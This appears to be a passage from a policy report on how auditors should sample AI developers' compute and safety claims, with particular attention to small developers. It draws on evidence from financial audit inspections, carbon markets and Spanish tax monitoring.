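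AI auditors will face the same conflict of interest, because under the Illinois law each large developer will hire its own auditor. Repeating a random share of the auditors' checks would also work for compute figures and many test scores. The size of the effect may differ for AI, since the researchers changed several things at once and smoke is easier to measure than most AI risks.

China's pilot carbon markets are a closer match for compute reporting, because firms calculate their emissions from fuel and electricity records, much as developers calculate compute from the number of chips and the hours they ran. In *Integrity of Firms' Emissions Reporting in China's Early Carbon Markets* (2019), Da Zhang and colleagues compared firms' own figures with those of outside verifiers. In Beijing, the average discrepancy fell from about 17 per cent in 2012 to about 4 per cent by 2014.

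AI developers may make many honest mistakes at first and fewer with practice, so the error rate in the first year of audits would be a poor guide to the rate in the fifth. But a smaller discrepancy is good news only if the verifiers are reliable. In Gujarat, auditors reported what the plants wanted, which left almost no gap between their reports and the plants' interests.

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides rules for audits more than error rates. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission's rules require these audits to give reasonable assurance, which involves a fuller examination than limited assurance. Auditors choose their own samples but must justify the size and method. They also apply a materiality threshold, which the rules do not set at a single percentage for every duty. An AI regulator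 could adopt this approach almost unchanged, since it suits a mixture of numbers and written safeguards.

The results of such audits are harder to reuse. An auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 40 duties and a 2 per cent chance of failing each (both figures are invented), it would have a 55 per cent chance of a negative opinion. Counting the AI developers that received negative opinions would exaggerate the error rate in the same way, so auditors should publish the number of claims they checked and the result for each.

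## Whether attention to the largest claims misses errors by smaller developers

Suppose that in the example of 20 reports, the only false ones are 3 of the 12 small reports. If the auditor makes ten selections by weight, each small report has a 12.5 per cent chance of being selected. If we treat these chances as independent, the probability that the auditor misses all three false reports is 0.875^3, or about 67 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to give each small report a 63 per cent chance of being selected, about five times as high.

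The method still worked as designed. The three false reports together weigh 37.5 points out of 1,000, well below the tolerable misstatement of 300 and even below the stricter limit of 100. An auditor who missed them and accepted the 20 reports as a whole would have reached the right conclusion. Anyone who finds this unacceptable is objecting to the weights, because they believe a false report from a small developer matters more than 12.5 points.

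The case for concentrating on the largest claims depends on four premises:

1. A claim's weight tracks the harm that would follow if it were false.
2. Small errors remain unimportant when added together.
3. Small reporters are not much more often wrong than large ones.
4. Firms do not change what they report in order to escape attention.

Most of the evidence on these premises comes from financial auditing and tax.

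### Does weight track harm?

An auditor who weights developers by compute, revenue or number of users will give little weight to small ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make size a poor guide to harm. The best of them have trailed the leading closed models by months rather than years, and some come from developers with far less money than the leaders. A dangerous capability that first appears in a leading company's model may therefore appear in a smaller developer's model before the next yearly audit.

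The three-question scale can give a small developer's claim more weight than the same claim from a larger one. The biology claim had a weight of 32, which included a safeguard score of 2 for filters that no outsider had tested. If the small developer made that claim about an open-weight model, people who downloaded the model could remove its filters. If nothing else would stop misuse, the safeguard score would rise to 4 and the weight to 64.

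The leading developer's claim may still deserve extra weight because its model is the first with the capability, so nobody has had time to prepare defences, and a false claim would leave people without warning. But that hardly justifies giving a large report 16 times the weight of a small one, as the example does, if both contain the same claim about equally capable models.

Harm can also depend on companies that don't train models. Many people who run an open-weight model on their own computers use a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A third party usually makes this copy. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of one common type of quantised file on Hugging Face. None of the 198 collections within the study's scope, which came from 61 publishers, fully recorded the software environment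 used to make the copies. Outsiders therefore could not confirm from the published record alone that a copy faithfully reproduced the original.

The copies are not necessarily faulty. Liu and Tsai could recreate only one of eight files, taken from four collections, using just the information on the model cards. Once they supplied two technical details that the cards omitted, they could recreate seven on a common type of processor. But an audit of the original developer would not cover any of these copies, however large the developer. An auditor who weighted publishers by training compute would give the copies' publishers no weight, whereas weighting by downloads would at least include the popular ones.

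Looking only at the most popular items can give a wrong picture. Liu and Tsai had language-model agents search 12 model cards, most of them chosen for their high download counts, for the exact version of the software that made each copy. None of the 12 listed it. A scan of all 198 cards then found the version on 19, of which 18 used the standard templates of two publishers that had no cards among the 12.

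Twelve cards picked at random would also have missed all 19 about 29 per cent of the time, so the small sample partly explains the miss. The first check missed useful information rather than an error, but a check like this could also miss an error in a publisher's standard template, which would affect every card based on it.

### Do small errors add up?

Financial auditors face this question when they audit a parent company together with its subsidiaries. The IAASB's standard for these audits, ISA 600, calls each part of the group a component. Under the original version, auditors examined significant components directly, such as those with more than 15 per cent of the group's assets or profit. For the rest, they could often rely on broad comparisons of figures. If this work did not give them enough evidence, they also had to examine some of the smaller components and vary their choice from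 year to year.

The revised standard, which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023, drops the category of significant components and has auditors decide what to check based on the risk of material misstatement instead. It also requires them to set performance materiality lower for a component than for the whole group, to allow for aggregation risk.

An auditor can treat the 20 reports like the components of a group. The 12 small ones weigh 150 points in total. If the limit for tolerable misstatement is 300 points, they could not exceed it even if all 12 were false, but if the limit is 100, nine false ones would exceed it. Whether small errors together exceed the limit therefore depends on where it is set and on how many small developers there are.

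Suppose 60 small developers filed reports instead of 12, and a quarter of them were false. The 15 false reports would weigh 187.5 points, about as much as one large report. An auditor using the same interval of 100 would make 16 selections and have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 15. Sampling by weight therefore works fairly well when there are many false reports from small developers, but is weak when there are only a few and their total weight is lowest.

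For some dangers, however, the total is the wrong measure. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model whose safeguards fail, even if the safeguards at 19 other developers are sound. If each of the 12 small developers has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of making a false claim about such safeguards, the chance that at least one of the claims is false is 46 per cent. A sample that omits any of the 12 can't rule out a false claim. An auditor should therefore keep claims of this kind out of the general total and check them at every developer whose model is capable enough to pose the danger.

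### Are small reporters more often wrong?

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI developers of different sizes make false claims. The PCAOB's inspections of American audit firms offer an indirect comparison, although they measure the quality of audits rather than the accuracy of the companies' accounts. The PCAOB records a serious deficiency when it believes an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

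The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The figures for the last three groups come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), and those for 2024 are estimates. The 2025 figures cover only the six largest firms and come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
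|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Outside the global networks, more than 100 listed clients | 53% | 52% | |
| Outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 67% | 61% | |
| Members of global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 35% | 26% | |

In 2024, small firms outside the global networks had a deficiency rate three times that of the Big Four. Network members with equally few American clients had a rate of only 26 per cent, so the difference is not simply one of size. Some of these members are large firms in their own countries, and shared methods and training may also help. If they do, an auditor of AI developers should ask whether a small developer uses well-tested evaluation software or has written its own.

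The Big Four's improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, told Ho and Flook that this resulted from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rate for the Big Four as a whole fell from 20 to 8 per cent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and puts the odds of the fall happening by chance alone at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient towards the largest firms after a change of leadership and budget cuts, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

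Doubt about the Big Four's true rate in 2025 does not change the comparison between large and small firms. Even if that rate was 17 per cent, BDO and Grant Thornton had twice that rate, and the gap was already wide in 2024. Similar doubt matters more for AI, because if a regulator treats the largest developers more gently, their low error rates will make small developers seem to need more attention than they do.

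A more serious limitation is that the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random, so the rates don't measure how often each firm's audits fall short. Small firms may have riskier clients, or the inspectors may be better at picking out their weak audits. The PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* warns that the reviewed audits are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable among firms.

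A weak audit also does not necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Only 1 of the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The Center represents the audit profession and so has an interest in distinguishing weak audits from wrong accounts, but the distinction is sound.

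Research on errors in financial accounts has its own bias. In 1981, Johnson, Leitch and Neter examined errors in 55 audits of money owed to companies and 26 audits of inventory, including how an error's size relates to the item's recorded amount. Some of their main findings contradicted auditors' expectations, and they called for others to repeat the work. Wright points out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that such studies have mostly used errors that auditors detected, assuming that undetected errors are either few or similar to the detected ones.

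If auditors examine large items more closely than small ones, the error rates they record may not show which are wrong more often. As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of large items and 20 per cent of small ones are wrong, and the auditor catches 90 per cent of the errors in large items but only 30 per cent of those in small ones. The records would show error rates of 9 per cent for large items and 6 per cent for small ones, even though small items are wrong twice as often.

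The inspection results suggest that small AI developers are probably wrong more often, since they too have fewer specialists and less internal review, but the evidence is too indirect to estimate how much more often.

### Do firms avoid closer monitoring?

Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Firms just above and just below that threshold pay the same taxes and keep the same records, but the unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority, and its auditors are better qualified. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) used this difference to study how firms respond to closer monitoring alone. The data covered 285,570 firms with reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

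Without the €6 million limit, the number of firms should fall gradually as revenue rises. Instead, unusually many firms reported revenue just below the limit, and unusually few just above it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the data, compared it with the actual numbers, and estimated that firms near the limit reduced their reported revenue by about €94,000 on average, or 1.6 per cent.

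This average includes firms that did not respond, perhaps because a firm that hides revenue may have to keep a second set of books or turn away customers who pay by card. Among firms that did respond, the average reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 per cent of revenue.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that firms below the limit were at least partly misreporting their figures, because a real cut in sales alone cannot explain how spending differed across the limit. If firms had stayed small only by selling less, spending on both materials and wages should have been a larger share of revenue just above the limit than just below it. The wage share was higher above the limit, but the materials share was lower.

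Firms seem to have cared more about monitoring than about tax rates. Small firms also qualified for a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but firms did not cluster below the revenue limit for that rate. A smaller cluster appeared near €4.75 million, which Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez link to a requirement to hire an outside auditor. They are cautious about this link because the requirement also depends on other measures of size.

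An AI developer close to a compute threshold has a similar incentive to underreport. Lowering its figure by 4.6 to 8.7 per cent would not look suspicious on its own, because the change is within the European Commission's 30 per cent margin. The researchers looked for a cluster of reports just below €6 million. A regulator could do the same just below 10^25 operations, but too few models are that large for it to tell a real cluster from chance.

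Closer monitoring also appears to change the profits that firms report. Reported taxable profit averaged about 5 per cent of revenue below the €6 million limit and 6 per cent above it, and the gap persisted among firms far from the limit. The clustering was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants, whose sales to the public leave fewer records for auditors to compare. Extra auditors therefore seem to be most effective where other parties hold matching records. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has bills that auditors can compare with the developer's training compute claims, but outside parties usually hold no matching records of internal safety tests.

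The published version of the study, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), estimates that extending closer monitoring to smaller firms would bring substantial benefits. In an article for the University of Warwick, Almunia proposes replacing the fixed limit with enforcement that increases with a firm's size and complexity.

Sampling by weight already works roughly like a gradual scale. A developer that reduces its report's weight from 50 to 47 lowers its chance of selection only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the auditor checked every report with a weight of 50 or more and no others, the same reduction would cut that chance from 100 per cent to zero. Developers therefore gain much less from a small reduction under a gradual scale, but a fixed legal threshold would still give them a reason to stay just below it.

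### Reasons to check large developers first

The Spanish figures also show why authorities concentrate on large firms. Those in the special unit made up 2 per cent of the firms that filed corporate tax returns, but they reported about 80 per cent of taxable profits. An auditor with very little time should start with them. Leading AI developers similarly serve far more people than small ones do, and they run the most capable models internally before anyone else has comparable systems. It is less clear whether an auditor's tenth check should also go to a large developer.

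Cost is a good reason to limit checks on small developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, but 10 to 20 per cent for one earning $3 million. A small developer facing this cost might leave the market, or publish fewer claims so that an auditor has less to check. Either result could leave the public with less information.

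The serious failures of 2026 also seem to support concentrating attention on the largest developers, since the best-known cases, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, involved them. Their agents are more capable, so a failure of containment can do more damage. But large developers have more staff to notice failures and more outsiders watching them. Suppose large and small developers had the same number of incidents, but the large ones noticed and disclosed 80 per cent of theirs and the small ones 20 per cent (invented figures). The public would hear about four times as many incidents at large developers as at small ones. The known cases therefore justify close attention to large developers without showing that small ones are safer.

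### Reserving checks for small developers

A simple remedy is to give every developer a minimum chance of selection. In the example of 20 reports, the auditor could draw 3 of the 10 selections from the small reports, with equal chances, and the other 7 from the large and medium reports, by weight. The chance of missing all three false small reports then falls from 67 to 38 per cent.

The large and medium reports together weigh 850 points, so seven selections require an interval of about 121 points. A medium report weighs 50 points, so its chance of selection falls from 0.5 to 50/121, or about 0.41. Each large report still weighs more than the interval, so the auditor continues to check all three.

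The table compares this plan with sampling by weight alone and with a rotation. In the rotation, the auditor checks four small reports each year, which covers every small developer within three years and leaves six selections for the large and medium reports. The last column gives the chance that the auditor never checks a particular small developer in three years.

| Plan | Chance for a medium report | Chance for a small report | Chance of missing all three false small reports | Small developer unchecked for three years |
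|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten by weight | 50% | 12.5% | 67% | 67% |
| Three reserved for small reports | 41% | 25% | 38% | 42% |
| Four small reports a year, in rotation | 35% | 33% | 25% | 0% |

If every small report were false, the reserve would increase the expected weight of the errors found by about 19 points (150 × 0.125). If every medium report were false, the reserve would reduce that weight by about 22 points (250 × 0.088). The reserve therefore finds more error by weight only if a small report is at least 1.2 times as likely to be false as a medium one. The difference between small and large audit firms was much bigger than that, although those rates are not directly comparable. If small reports should be weighted at more than 12.5 points each, the reserve is worthwhile even at a lower error rate among them.

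The plan with the reserve takes slightly more work, covering about eight reports on average, against seven for the ten weighted selections. Stratified selection of three large, two medium and two small reports takes exactly seven checks and has a 55 per cent chance of missing all three small reports that are false.

If a check catches only half of the false reports, the reserve lowers the chance of finding none of the three from 82 to 66 per cent, instead of from 67 to 38 per cent. Superficial checks of small developers would therefore lose much of the benefit.

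### Rotation

American law already requires regular inspections of small audit firms, though less often than of large ones. The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. In 2024, it reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Less than a third of these (255) were by the Big Four, whose clients make up about 80 per cent of the market value of listed American companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, also requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years.

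Rotation guarantees coverage, but if the order is fixed, each developer knows in which years it won't be checked. To avoid this, the auditor can draw each year's four developers at random from those not yet checked in the current rotation, then draw one more from those already checked. The PCAOB likewise uses random selection to make its choice of audits less predictable.

If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, the interval that Gomez and colleagues estimated, it will release about ten in the three years between checks. Rotation therefore suits claims about governance better than claims about a particular model, for which a random draw soon after each release would be more useful.

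An auditor that checks different small developers each year will also find it harder to tell whether they are improving. Among the firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, for example, the deficiency rate fell from 67 to 61 per cent, but the two figures cover different groups of firms. If the auditor draws each year's group at random, the results are at least comparable on average. With only four reports in each group, though, one false report changes the error rate by 25 percentage points.

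### Tolerances that depend on size

Regulators can also reduce the burden on small companies by allowing them a larger percentage error. In the EU's emissions trading system, outside verifiers generally use a materiality level of 5 per cent of reported emissions for plants that emit up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 2 per cent for larger ones. A plant that reports 400,000 tonnes can therefore be wrong by 20,000 tonnes before the error is material by size. A plant that reports 4 million tonnes can be wrong by 80,000, despite its stricter percentage.

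Basing an auditor's tolerance for error on size works for emissions because every tonne counts equally towards the total. For compute figures that decide which laws apply, distance from the threshold is a better basis for the tolerance than the developer's size. Safety claims without numbers have no percentage to adjust. A larger tolerance also does not make an auditor more likely to check a small developer.

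For safety claims, the auditor can cover more small developers by checking less of each report. Suppose a full check of a small report takes 12 weeks and a check of its most important claim takes 3 (both figures are invented). The three reserved checks would take 36 weeks, and in that time the auditor could instead check the most important claim at all 12 small developers. The auditor would learn nothing about the other claims in those reports. But if each developer's most important claim were that its model cannot help with biological weapons, the auditor would have checked that claim at every small developer.
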